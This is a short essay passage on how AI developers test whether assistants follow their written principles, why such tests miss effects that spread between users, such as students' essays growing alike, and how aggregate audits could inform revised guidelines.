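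Developers already test whether their models follow written rules. OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that covers as many statements in its Model Spec as possible, with a few examples for each. Such a test can show whether an assistant flatters someone in a given situation. To test for diversity, a developer could send the same request 1,000 times, in the various wordings people use, and measure how much the replies differ. This would take hours and would directly check whether the assistant follows a policy of varying its replies.

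Neither test shows what people do with the replies. Students offered three outlines might nearly all choose the first, and students asked for their own ideas might get them from a friend who used the same assistant. A trial on a random half of users would again miss the effects that pass between people. Measuring those would require randomizing by region and waiting a long time.

A company can still use aggregate measures to revise its written principles. Anthropic says its more specific guidelines often draw on patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal. If an audit found that students' essays were becoming more alike, the company could add a guideline about asking students for their own ideas first. People would have to interpret the finding and decide what to write, so this process would be slower than training on a diversity score and much less likely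 to distort the measure. To judge whether the new guideline helped, the company would need measurements from before it took effect. Anthropic's survey can't provide wellbeing measurements from before the constitution, because the company published the constitution in January 2026 and first surveyed users in March.
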